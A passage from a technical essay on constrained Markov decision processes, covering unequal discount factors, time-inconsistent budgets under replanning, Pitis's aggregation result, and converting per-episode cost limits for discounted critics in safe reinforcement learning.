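Feinberg and Shwartz also proved that a finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the date and, after some date, only on the state. Their 1995 paper, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, extends this result to constrained problems. If any policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy has the same structure as in the single-factor case. It is deterministic and stationary from some step on, and randomisation before that step adds at most as many extra actions in total as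 there are constraints. The robots with unequal factors follow this pattern, since each has one budget and makes one random choice.

### Why the policy settles

Carmon (2007) reviews the argument in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*. If γ_c is the larger factor and the penalised total from step n onwards is divided by $\gamma_c^n$, the cost part has the same form at every n, while the reward part is multiplied by $(\gamma_r/\gamma_c)^n$, which shrinks as n grows.

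Let ε be the least that an agent can lose on the cost part through one action that isn't optimal for cost. With finitely many states and actions, ε is the smallest of a finite list of positive numbers, so it is positive. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest discounted reward that any policy can earn. Once

$$\Big(\frac{\gamma_r}{\gamma_c}\Big)^n R\;<\;\varepsilon,$$

no possible gain in reward can make up for a mistake about cost. From then on, the agent uses only actions that are optimal for cost. If several remain, it chooses among them by reward. With more than two discount factors, the same argument applies again to the remaining actions and the next-largest factor, and it ends after finitely many rounds.

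For the robot with γ_c = 0.999, R is 1,000 deliveries and ε is the charge for a single collision, 0.0036. The inequality guarantees that the robot parks for good by step 1,385. It actually parks for good at step 820, so the bound is not tight.

With infinitely many actions or states, ε can be zero and the policy may keep changing forever. For example, suppose an agent receives offers with gains anywhere between 0 and 1, and immediately incurs one unit of cost for each offer it accepts. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.95, it accepts gains above $\lambda(0.95/0.99)^t$, a threshold that keeps falling but never reaches zero.

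Carmon also tested whether the argument extends to non-exponential discount functions, and found two ways it can fail. In one example, the agent can stay where it is and earn 6 per step, or move up and earn nothing now but 8 per step afterwards. It weights these rewards by the average of $0.75^n$ and $0.25^n$. At a factor of 0.75 the two plans tie, so the $0.25^n$ half decides in favour of staying. But if the agent also gets 100 per step for being up, weighted by $0.25^n$, this extra reward fades as fast as the advantage of staying and outweighs it. The agent then moves up at every date, even though the weight on its first set of rewards fades more slowly overall.

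The other example has a discount function that falls at every step but gives double weight to every sixth date. The agent chooses repeatedly between a reward of 3 with a two-step cycle and a reward of 4 with a four-step cycle. Always taking the 4 scores 8.17, and always taking the 3 scores 6.79. Alternating between them in time with the double weights scores 8.19, and the best policy never becomes stationary.

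### Adding the date to the state

The linear program for one discount factor describes a policy by a single set of weights. With two factors, every policy has one set of weights for reward and another for cost, and each set satisfies its own flow constraint. If the program treated the two sets as separate variables, its solution could have the robot take the fast route when counting deliveries but stay parked when counting collisions. For a stationary policy, we could prevent this by requiring both sets to give the same action probabilities, but that condition isn't linear.

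There is a way to get back to an ordinary problem, which both Carmon and Feinberg and Shwartz use. Let the state be the pair (s, t), so that it includes the date, and let $\bar\gamma$ be the larger of the two factors. Then replace the reward and cost of each step by

$$\Big(\frac{\gamma_r}{\bar\gamma}\Big)^t r(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big(\frac{\gamma_c}{\bar\gamma}\Big)^t c(s,a),$$

and discount both with $\bar\gamma$. The powers of $\bar\gamma$ cancel, so both totals are the same as before. A stationary policy for the enlarged problem can choose different actions in the same place at different dates, which is exactly the freedom that the robot needs.

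The enlarged problem has infinitely many states, one copy of the original set for each date. A linear program can use separate weights for each date up to some step N, as in the finite-horizon problem, which leaves a small error from everything later. If γ_c is 0.999 and the later steps may account for at most 1% of the largest possible discounted cost, N has to be about 4,600. With 100 states and 5 actions, the program then has about 2.3 million variables. The 1995 paper by Feinberg and Shwartz includes a linear programming method for approximate solutions. Their *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an implementable algorithm for an optimal policy when one discounted cost is minimised and another, with a different discount factor, has a limit.

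*Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* uses mixed integer programming to search only among policies that always take the same action in the same state, whatever the date. Mixed integer programming is a form of linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such policies are easy to run and check, but they can earn much less than the best policy overall. The robot's best stationary deterministic policy is always to take the slow route, which earns 600 discounted deliveries in all three rows of the table.

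### Discounted reward and average cost

A long-run average is the extreme case of slow discounting. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* studies a weighted sum of discounted and average reward. It finds that randomised stationary policies can beat deterministic ones, and that policies which change over time can beat both. It also finds that an optimal policy may not exist, as in the delayed-cost example, where the agent could always gain by stopping a little later.

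To see the optimum disappear, we can replace the average cost with a normalised discounted total and move γ_c towards 1. Suppose the agent incurs the costs immediately, γ_r is 0.99, and the agent subtracts 100 times its normalised cost from its discounted reward.

| γ_c | Step after which the agent rejects every offer |
|---|---|
| 0.9999 | about 463 |
| 0.99999 | about 688 |
| 0.999999 | about 917 |

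For every γ_c below 1, there is an optimal policy that stops at a definite time. That time grows without bound as γ_c approaches 1, and under the true average every stopping time is too early.

Feinberg and Shwartz therefore consider two discount factors, one of them close to 1, which is a more natural combination. The research they survey shows that, for a wide class of models, a designer who insists on using the average can still get as close as desired to the best score by switching, after some date, to the policy that is best for the average alone.

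### Putting off the target

An optimum can also fail to exist when the constraint is to reach a target eventually. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. An agent can wait at the start at no cost, or move to the target at a cost of 1. It must reach the target with probability 1 while minimizing its discounted cost. The discounted cost here is the objective (minus the reward, in our terms), and the constraint is undiscounted.

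If the agent leaves with probability δ at each step and the discount factor is β, its expected discounted cost is

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\beta(1-\delta)}.$$

| δ | Average number of steps until it leaves | Discounted cost with β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.917 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.503 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.010 |

Every policy in the table reaches the target with certainty, and each has a lower cost than the one above it. The cost approaches zero, but it equals zero only if the agent waits forever and never reaches the target. Adding a cost for waiting doesn't necessarily prevent delay. If each step of waiting costs 0.1, the agent still gains by delaying whenever β is below 0.9, because one more step of delay lowers the cost of the trip by 1−β.

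The multiplier of the constraint in this example is zero. Allowing the agent to miss the target with some probability wouldn't lower the cost it can approach, because it can already get as close to zero as it likes. But removing the constraint wouldn't be harmless, because the agent would then never leave.

The 1995 theorem by Feinberg and Shwartz doesn't apply here because it requires the constraint to be a discounted total. If we instead discount arrivals by 0.999 per step and require a discounted arrival probability of at least 0.9, a best policy exists. The agent still delays, waiting about 105 steps before it leaves, and incurs a discounted cost of 0.35.

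Savas and colleagues prove that their problem always has a nearly optimal stationary policy. Their method first removes every action that lowers the best achievable probability of reaching the target. It then finds the lowest-cost policy without the constraint and gives every other remaining action a tiny probability. The resulting policy has a low cost and is always feasible, but in the example the agent takes as long as the designer's tolerance allows.

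### Can one reward stand in for both objectives?

A designer cannot always avoid these complications by combining both objectives into a single Markovian reward function (one that depends only on the current state and action) with a single discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that this is impossible under some plausible assumptions.

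The paper begins with a person who can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the person adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the person faces the same choice tomorrow, so they play again and end up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. No stationary policy gets above 3.00, since randomising between work and play only averages 3.00 and 1.00.

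Pitis assumes four axioms about preferences over possible futures:

- **Expected utility.** Each objective, and the combination of all of them, ranks uncertain futures consistently enough that an expected value can represent the ranking. These are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which include independence and continuity.
- **Dynamic consistency.** If the agent prefers one plan for tomorrow to another today, it has the same preference tomorrow.
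- **Pareto indifference.** If every objective is indifferent between two futures, so is the combination.
- **Technical conditions.** The method of combining works for any set of objectives, whatever their discount factors, and no objective has zero weight.

Expected utility and dynamic consistency imply a Bellman equation, in which the value of a plan is today's reward plus a discount factor times the value of the rest of the plan. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, expected utility and Pareto indifference imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that are the same in every state.

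The proof computes one quantity in two ways. Suppose the agent takes some action now and then follows one of two plans. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences between the plans from tomorrow onwards, according to each objective. Today's reward is the same under both plans, so it cancels. If we first split the combined value into objectives and then apply each objective's Bellman equation, the difference between the plans today is

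$$w_1\gamma_1D_1+w_2\gamma_2D_2.$$

If we first apply the Bellman equation of the combined value, with its own factor $\gamma_\Sigma$, and then split, the same difference is

$$\gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1D_1+w_2D_2).$$

We can choose two plans that have the same value under the first objective but not under the second. Then $D_1$ is zero, and the expressions can agree only if $\gamma_\Sigma=\gamma_2$. Plans that have the same value only under the second objective give $\gamma_\Sigma=\gamma_1$. So the two factors must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that the method works for any objectives.

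### Weights that remember

Pitis's remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step, so the weights change with the agent's history. In the example, the person starts with equal weights. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Another day of play is then worth 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.27, so the person works, as planned.

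For a CMDP, the weights start at 1 for reward and −λ for cost. After t steps, the ratio of their sizes is $\lambda(\gamma_c/\gamma_r)^t$, which is the same-date exchange rate from the start of this section. The agent needs to remember only one number for each objective. With constant discount factors, that number depends only on the date, so the remedy is to add the date to the state. If the factors depend on the states and actions along the way, the date no longer determines these numbers, so the agent tracks the numbers themselves.

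Pitis worries that, under his own solution, an agent that keeps to these weights follows the preferences of its first moment forever, which is troubling if each step stands for a new generation with its own preferences. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually forgets the old weights. At each step, a share η of the new weight comes from the updated old weight and the rest from the original weight, or from the current generation's weight if preferences have changed.

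This stops the exchange rate from drifting indefinitely, provided η is low enough. With λ = 2, factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.999 for cost, and η = 0.98, the rate levels off at 3.6 if the combined factor $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.99, and at 2.9 if $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.999. If η is instead 0.995 and $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.99, the rate grows without limit. The axioms don't determine $\gamma_\Sigma$, and Pitis warns that choosing it is a question of values. The choice affects the exchange rate here, though it didn't under the original remedy.

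### Which axiom would a defender of a fixed λ reject?

If the defender wants to keep only the multiplier calculated at the start fixed, they have nothing to reject, because Pitis's agent keeps that λ. What changes is the rate at which the agent trades reward against cost on a given date, so there is a conflict only if the defender wants that rate to be the same on every date.

An agent trained on r − λc with a single discount factor satisfies expected utility and dynamic consistency, so it must violate Pareto indifference whenever the objectives' true discount factors differ. Suppose the hospital doesn't discount injuries, so it is indifferent between one injury today and one at step 500. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would accept up to 152 injuries at step 500 to prevent one today.

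Another way is to keep both discount factors but restart the calculation at every date with the original λ. An agent that does this respects Pareto indifference but gives up dynamic consistency, as the procrastinator does.

A designer who treats the budget as a hard limit rejects a different condition of expected utility, continuity. The robot's best mixture of routes for a budget of 2 uses the whole budget, so adding even a tiny chance of always taking the fast route puts the robot over the limit. The designer then ranks the new mixture below staying parked. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of a bad option not reverse the ranking.

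The most promising defence is to reject the requirement that the method work for objectives with any discount factors. Pitis asks whether all objectives should share one "objective" time preference, but leaves the question open. The answer seems to depend on the reason for discounting. If γ reflects the chance that the process ends, and the costs would end with it, the same factor applies to reward and cost, and a fixed λ is justified. If the hospital discounts its income because money can earn interest, the two factors differ and the defence fails.

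## Does the exchange rate stay the same when the agent plans again?

Unequal discount factors make an agent's exchange rate change over time. Even with equal factors or no discounting, the rate can change if the agent solves its problem again partway through. A CMDP's budget limits the average cost over everything that might happen from the start. When the agent plans again, it already knows part of what happened, so it calculates a different average.

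### Haviv's example

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives the best-known example. A process starts in state x, where the agent has nothing to decide. With probability 1/2 the process enters chain 1 and stays there forever. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent chooses between chain 2 and chain 3, and it never leaves the chosen chain. Each chain contains some bad states.

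| Chain | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 5% |
| 3 | 20 | 10% |

The agent maximises its long-run average reward, and the expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. From x, a plan to choose chain 2 gives an expected share of 12.5%, the average of 20% and 5%, which is exactly at the limit. A plan to choose chain 3 gives 15%, so the agent must plan on chain 2. But if it reaches y and solves the problem again with the same limit, it switches to chain 3, which has a higher reward and is now allowed because its share is 10%.

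The 5% for chain 2 comes from the version of the figure in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023). With this number, the example works even if the agent can choose at random, because chain 2 already uses the whole allowance and even a small chance of choosing chain 3 would exceed it. If chain 2 had no bad states, the agent at x would plan to choose chain 3 half the time, and at y it would still switch to choosing it always.

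The exchange rate differs between states x and y. Moving from chain 2 to chain 3 adds 10 units of reward per step and 5 percentage points of time in bad states, or 2 units per point. At x, where the plan spends as much time in bad states as the limit allows, any multiplier of at least 2 per point is valid. At y, the multiplier is zero because the renewed limit doesn't bind.

### The budget that belongs to a later state

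Without constraints, a policy that is optimal at the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. This is Bellman's principle, and Haviv's example appears to violate it. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the principle still holds if we adjust the budget at each later state for what happens in the other branches.

Let p be the probability that the agent is in state y at date t, and let $c_{\text{other}}$ be its expected average cost if it is anywhere else at that date. Under the average criterion, the overall cost is $p\,J_c(y)+(1-p)\,c_{\text{other}}$. Setting a limit of d on this leaves the agent at y with a budget of

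$$d_y=\frac{d-(1-p)\,c_{\text{other}}}{p}.$$

In the example, the agent at y may spend at most (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 5% of its time in bad states, so it can only choose chain 2.

Their theorem assumes that a policy keeps to the budget, satisfies complementary slackness with some λ ≥ 0, and satisfies the average-reward Bellman equation for r − λc in every state it reaches. For any state y that the policy reaches, it is then also optimal for the problem that starts at y with budget $d_y$, and λ is still a valid multiplier. To prove this, they first note that the Bellman equation must hold at y, since the agent reaches y with positive probability. They then split the total cost by where the agent is at date t, which shows that the policy meets the budget $d_y$, and uses all of it if λ is positive. Finally, changing the budget only shifts the penalised reward by a constant, so the same actions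 remain optimal.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Haviv's example, because it assumes that all the states the policy reaches have the same long-run penalised reward. Chain 1 gives −0.2λ and chain 2 gives 10 − 0.05λ, which are equal only for a negative λ.

The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. Suppose a plan maximises its penalised score, reward minus λ times cost, from the start. If another continuation from y had a higher penalised score, the agent could switch to it on reaching y and raise the score of the whole plan, which is impossible. The original continuation therefore has the highest penalised score at y, so no continuation that costs the same or less can earn more. This argument works for finite horizons and when different chains have different gains, as in the multichain program. It also works when reward and cost share a single discount factor, because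 the reward and cost of any continuation from date t are both multiplied by the same $\gamma^t$.

### A branch that can no longer happen

Chong and colleagues are not satisfied with their answer. At y, the agent knows it will never enter chain 1, yet it can't choose chain 3 because of the bad states in chain 1. They quote Alexander Shapiro's requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios we already know can't happen.

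Their second example, "squander or save", has the opposite effect. An agent wins a lottery with a small probability ε. If it loses, it decides whether to buy a yacht, and if it wins, it decides whether to squander the money. The expected share of time that it spends broke may not exceed 30%. A loser who doesn't buy the yacht is broke 20% of the time, which leaves the winner with a limit of

$$\frac{0.3-0.2\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}=0.2+\frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

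If the chance of winning, ε, is 1 in 1,000, the limit on how often the winner may be broke works out to 10,020% of the time, so there is effectively no limit. Chong and colleagues say that the winner should squander the money if ε is below 1/11, but the limit already reaches 100% at ε = 1/8. The limit is so loose because winning is so rare that whatever the winner does barely changes the average, not because the winner is wealthy.

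The calculation assumes that the agent never chooses at random. If it could, losers might use the spare allowance themselves by buying the yacht about half the time. The best plan would then give the allowance to whichever branch gains more reward from it.

Chong and colleagues propose to constrain only what the agent controls. In Haviv's example, the designer would apply the 12.5% limit to chains 2 and 3 separately and exempt chain 1. The agent would then plan from the start to choose chain 3, and would keep that plan when it planned again. But the designer would have to accept bad states 15% of the time on average, so this solves a different problem from the original.

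Misra and colleagues want to control systems that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, and they object to safety guarantees that change with past outcomes. Their algorithm uses a separate multiplier for each state. It chooses chain 3 at y and then keeps that choice at x. They consider the example resolved, but this policy gives 15% at x, which exceeds their limit of 12.5% that also applies there.

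### Limits on every run

Haviv proposes limiting each run separately, so that the share of time in bad states is at most 12.5% with probability 1 and good runs can't offset bad ones. A policy meets this limit at the start exactly when it meets it from every state it can reach. Planning again therefore doesn't change which policies the agent may use, and the lottery winner, for example, can no longer squander the money.

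But in Haviv's example no policy satisfies this limit, because half of all runs enter chain 1 and spend 20% of their time in bad states. A limit on every run makes sense only if the agent can meet it even with bad luck.

Ross and Varadarajan reported earlier, in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, that limits on every run and limits on the expectation are equivalent for certain classes of process but lead to different policies in many others. For multichain processes, their *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* shows that if any policy meets the limit, a stationary policy can come as close as desired to the best reward.

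Osogami and Morimura (2012), in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, look for general conditions under which a problem is time-consistent, meaning that a policy that is optimal today is still optimal in every state it may reach tomorrow. An expected-reward objective causes no difficulty. They also require that any policy that satisfies the constraint today will satisfy it tomorrow, whatever happens in between. A cap on the largest possible cost meets this requirement because new information can only rule out possibilities, but a cap on the expected cost does not, as the jump from 12.5% to 20% on entering chain 1 shows.

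A second condition seems necessary too. If a policy would satisfy the constraint in every state it might reach tomorrow, it should also satisfy it today. Suppose a designer caps the largest possible cost at 5 today and at 10 from tomorrow. Every policy that passes today also passes tomorrow, but tomorrow the agent will want to use the higher cap. A limit on the cost of every run satisfies both conditions as long as the limit stays the same.

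Osogami and Morimura also show how much harm planning again can do. A traveller wants to get from A to C with the lowest expected travel time, subject to a cap of 130 minutes on a risk measure that gives long delays extra weight. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise. The traveller learns which it is only at the first stop, B or B′.

| Route | Normal traffic | Busy traffic |
|---|---|---|
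| A–B–C | 60 min | 120 min |
| A–B′–C | 70 min | 80 min with probability 0.8, otherwise 160 min |
| A–B′–B–C | 65 min | 125 min |

The best plan is to go to B′, then continue through B if traffic is normal and directly to C if it is busy. Its expected time is 71.2 minutes and its risk measure is about 128. But if the traveller reaches B′, finds busy traffic and plans again, the direct road has a risk measure of about 144, so the traveller has to go through B. The traveller therefore always takes the route A–B′–B–C, which is five minutes longer than A–B–C in any traffic.

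### Where the agent starts

In discounted problems, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts, even in very small models. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay for no reward and no cost, or move right for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. On the right, it stays forever and gets a reward of 1 and a cost of −1 at every step. The total discounted cost may not exceed zero.

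With γ = 1/4, moving costs 1 immediately and earns back only 1/3 later, so its total cost is 2/3. An agent that starts on the right has a total cost of −4/3. The best policy on the left depends on how likely the agent was to start there:

| Probability of starting on the left | Best policy on the left |
|---|---|
| up to 2/3 | Always move |
| 7/9 | Move with probability 1/2 at each step |
| 1 | Never move |

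Suppose the probability is 7/9 and the agent starts on the left. Its plan allows it a discounted cost of 8/21, or about 0.38, because starting on the right would give a negative cost that offsets it. If the agent instead plans again with a budget of zero, it has to stay on the left forever.

The robot that can be free or jammed is an example where λ changes too, even though the process is unichain. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 0.5 discounted collisions, λ was 0.5 when the robot started free and 1.5 when it started jammed. Suppose the robot now recomputes the best stationary policy at every step, each time with the full budget of 0.5 and its current state as the start. When free, it still drives fast about 5% of the time. When jammed, it pushes with probability only 2/7, although its original plan was to push every time. Over the whole run it has 0.42 discounted collisions and makes 10.14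 deliveries. The best policy with the same number of collisions makes 10.21.

In this case, planning again makes the robot too cautious, but the outcome depends on which optimal plan it picks. Another optimal plan for a free robot is to toss a fair coin once, drive fast for one step if it lands heads, and drive slowly from then on. For a jammed robot, an equally good plan is to push if the coin lands heads and wait for help if it lands tails. A robot that restarts these plans at every step tosses a new coin each time and has 3.8 discounted collisions, about 7.5 times its budget.

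### The leftover budget

To plan again without these errors, the agent must start from what is left of its budget. In a discounted problem, the expected total cost is the expected spending before date t, discounted to the start, plus $\gamma^t$ times the expected cost from date t onwards, measured in the units of that date. If the total may not exceed d, the later costs may on average be at most

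$$d_t=\frac{d-\text{expected discounted spending before }t}{\gamma^t}.$$

The budget at date t, $d_t$, becomes $d_{t+1}=(d_t-\bar c_t)/\gamma$ at the next date, where $\bar c_t$ is the expected cost at date t. Any unused budget therefore grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each step. If the robot drives slowly for ten steps, its budget of 0.5 grows to 1.43. If cost has its own discount factor, $\gamma_c$ replaces γ in these formulas, and λ drifts as in the previous section. With a finite horizon and no discounting, the remaining budget is the original budget minus the expected cost so far.

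The leftover budget is an average over the states the agent might be in, and the right share can differ greatly between states. Under the plan with a single coin toss, the robot drives fast at the first step with probability 1/2 and uses 0.35 expected collisions, which leaves (0.5 − 0.35)/0.9 = 1/6. With probability 1/6 the robot is then jammed and needs a budget of 1 to push itself free. Otherwise it is free and needs nothing. With these shares, λ = 0.5 is still valid in both states. If a jammed robot restarts with 0.5 instead, it has only half its share, and its λ triples.

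An agent that plans by dynamic programming therefore has to decide how to divide the leftover budget. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) describes two ways of doing this. In Chen and Blankenship's method, the agent chooses an action together with a budget for each possible next state. In Piunovskiy and Mao's method, it tracks the probability of each state and the average leftover. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) points out that both methods lead to difficult computations.

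Chang avoids the division by giving each state a fixed limit, equal to the expected cost of a reference policy from that state. In each state, the agent may take only actions that keep the expected cost within this limit if it follows the reference policy afterwards. The best policy built from these actions is the same for every starting state, so the agent keeps it when it plans again. This policy can earn less reward than the best policy for the actual starting state, because the agent can't offset a higher cost in one state with a lower cost in another.

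### Three ways to carry on

So far, the remaining budget has depended on expected spending. An agent could instead subtract what it has actually spent, so that its remaining budget depends on chance.

To compare the approaches, suppose the hospital robot has two shifts, no discounting and a total budget of 4.5 expected collisions. In the first shift it has no choice of route. It has 0 collisions if the corridors are empty and 4 if they are crowded, and the two are equally likely. In the second shift it can stay parked, take the slow route (6 deliveries, 1 collision) or take the fast route (10 deliveries, 4 collisions). The first shift uses 2 expected collisions, which leaves 2.5 for the second. The best plan takes each route with probability 1/2, and λ is 4/3.

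| What the robot does after the first shift | λ after 0 collisions | λ after 4 collisions | Average deliveries in shift 2 | Expected collisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps λ and the original plan | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Restarts with the full budget | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Subtracts its actual collisions | 0 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.25 |

The first robot has to remember its plan as well as λ, because the slow and fast routes tie at λ = 4/3. The robot that restarts takes the fast route every time and exceeds the budget. The robot that subtracts its actual collisions from the budget takes the fast route after an empty corridor. After a crowded one, it has only 0.5 left in the budget, so it stays parked half the time and takes the slow route otherwise.

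Keeping λ fixed gives more deliveries because the next unit of budget is then worth the same whether the corridor was empty or crowded. The robot that tracks its spending has half a collision to spare after an empty corridor, while the same half would be worth three deliveries after a crowded one. But after a crowded first shift, the robot with a fixed λ can expect 6.5 collisions in total, while the robot that tracks its spending never plans for more than 4.5. A hospital with hundreds of robots may care only about the average and should keep λ fixed. If it has one robot and each pair of shifts should stay within 4.5, tracking is better. Restarting seems hard to justify for either purpose.

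When total spending must not exceed d in any run, the natural method is to track the remaining budget. Piunovskiy adds the budget left after actual spending to the state and gives an infinite penalty to any policy that lets it fall below zero. This makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, so Bellman's principle holds and the agent's original plan is still optimal whenever it plans again. The exchange rate is now the slope of the value function with respect to the remaining budget, so it can change each time the agent incurs a cost.

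Piunovskiy's example is a server that handles one customer at a time and turns away anyone who arrives while it is busy. It can pay extra to work faster. If total extra spending has a hard limit and isn't discounted, the only optimal policy is to work fast whenever there is a customer and the remaining budget covers the expense. If the limit applies to expected spending instead, and the objective and the spending have the same discount factor, many policies are optimal.

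Hard limits suit this server because the cost of each decision is known in advance. A robot with 0.5 collisions left can't have half a collision, so under a hard limit it would have to avoid any risk of one. Piunovskiy suggests that researchers have paid less attention to such limits because often no policy can meet them.

### When restarting does no harm

For a unichain process under the average criterion, all three agents can use the same policy and the same λ. Neither the starting state nor any finite number of past costs affects the linear program, so the agent solves the same program each time. Under a stationary policy, the actual average cost equals its expected value with probability 1, so an agent that tracks its past costs has nothing to correct in the long run.

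This holds only if the agent chooses the same stationary policy each time. In the earlier example with delayed costs, it was also optimal to accept every offer for a million steps and only then become selective. An agent that adopts this plan again every day never becomes selective, and its average cost is 1 instead of 0.1.

In a weakly communicating process, λ is again the same from every state, but restarting can lower the reward. The robot with two rooms can earn 1/2 on average by tossing a coin once and then staying in room A or room B forever. If it tosses the coin again at every step, it still spends half its time in each room and meets the budget, but it uses half of its steps in room A to leave, so it earns only 1/4. In multichain processes, λ can change, as in Haviv's example.

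With a finite horizon, restarting is usually worse. Suppose the robot has 100 shifts and a total budget of 200 collisions. It should average 2 collisions per shift, with λ = 4/3. If it starts every shift with a fresh budget of 200, spread evenly over the remaining shifts, it takes the fast route more and more often. It takes only the fast route for the last 50 shifts, and for the last 49 the budget is more than that route uses, so λ is zero. The robot has about 338 collisions in total.

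### Agents that can see what is left

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* puts the remaining budget into the state of a language-model agent. The agent has a multi-turn task and a budget of text tokens, tool calls or steps. At every turn, it receives a message with its total and remaining budget. The remaining budget falls by the amount each turn actually uses, without discounting.

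Showing the agent its remaining budget isn't enough. Before training, models with 4 and 9 billion parameters could see how much was left but still struggled to finish tasks within budget. Training them with penalties for exceeding the budget substantially improved their results, including for budgets not used in training.

Two of the training methods learn a multiplier that penalizes exceeding the budget. They learn a separate one for each total budget used in training, because a single constraint across all budgets would let the agent exceed small budgets and compensate by staying under large ones. The multiplier stays the same within a task, so the agent itself has to learn how to respond as its budget runs down.

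## What happens when training discounts costs but the limit counts them all?

The token budgets in the previous section fall by the number of tokens the agent uses, without discounting. Many safety limits for trained robots also count costs without discounting, such as at most 25 per episode. But the training algorithm usually relies on a critic, a neural network that predicts the discounted total of future costs from each state and action, so its estimate and the limit are in different units.

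### Where the two counts come from

In deep reinforcement learning, the discounted form goes back to *Constrained Policy Optimization*, in which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) train neural-network policies under cost limits. They define a policy's cost as an infinite discounted sum, using the same γ as for reward. This lets them predict a new policy's cost from data on the old one, and they prove a bound on how far any single update can exceed the limit. But the bound applies to the discounted total, and their derivation also weights the visited states by $\gamma^t$.

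Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, define their constraint in the same way. They then test on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots, and compare the average cost of an episode with a limit of 25. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, define a problem that discounts rewards but counts every cost in full over an episode of 1,000 steps. The limit is 25 for a navigation task and 10 for six locomotion tasks. Their cost critic still uses a discount factor of 0.99.

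### Converting the limit

If costs occur evenly, there is a simple conversion. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give it for an episode of N steps:

$$\text{discounted limit}=\text{cost rate}\times\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 costs in 1,000 steps becomes a discounted limit of 0.025 × 99.996, or about 2.5. The paper's own tests allow at most 10% of steps to be dangerous, which gives a discounted limit of 10.

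A designer who forgets the conversion and enters 25 lets the robot incur ten times as many costs as intended, because 250 evenly spread costs have a discounted total of 25.

The converted limit can fail too. Suppose the robot has no costs in the first half of the episode and one at every step of the second half. The discounted total of these 500 costs is

$$0.99^{500}\times\frac{1-0.99^{500}}{0.01}\approx0.65,$$

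about a quarter of the limit. The robot could even have a cost at every step from step 367 onwards, 633 in all, and stay just below 2.5. But a robot with costs at the first three steps and none afterwards has a total of 2.97, which breaks the limit.

Ma and colleagues explicitly assume that costs occur uniformly. Training doesn't enforce this assumption, and an agent can benefit from violating it whenever it can collect reward early and incur the cost late.

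### Reading the critic at every step

The failure with late costs occurs when the algorithm uses the critic's prediction only at the start of the episode. Suppose we instead average the critic's predictions over all 1,000 steps. A cost at step j adds 1 to the prediction at that step, 0.99 to the one before, and so on. Unless j is early in the episode, these additions sum to nearly 100, so each cost adds about 0.1 to the average. Then 25 costs give an average of about 2.5, as intended, while the 500 costs in the second half give about 50 and break the limit.

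This average underestimates early costs instead, because few steps come before them. A robot could have a cost at each of the first 79 steps and still pass, which is about three times the intended number but far fewer than 633.

Ma and colleagues apply the limit to each state separately. A second network gives every state its own multiplier, which rises when the expected discounted cost from that state exceeds the limit. They define the constraint for starting states, but train on states from all parts of past episodes. If a policy meets a limit h at every state it visits, the timing of costs hardly matters. To see this, let $V_t$ be the expected discounted cost from step t onwards. The expected cost at step t is $V_t-\gamma V_{t+1}$, and adding these up over the episode gives at most

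$$V_0+(1-\gamma)(V_1+\cdots+V_{N-1})\;\le\;h\,\big[1+(1-\gamma)(N-1)\big].$$

With h = 2.5, the expected count is at most 27.5, close to the intended 25. The policy with 500 late costs fails this test badly, because its discounted cost from step 500 is 99.

In their two obstacle-avoidance tasks, 6.4% and 6.1% of the agents' actions were dangerous, compared with 9.8% to 16.7% for three methods that limit only the expectation over starting states. The agents also earned less reward. The experiment compares whole algorithms, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the treatment of late costs. In some states no policy can meet the limit, and the multiplier keeps growing there.

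### A true count for λ, a discounted cost for each decision

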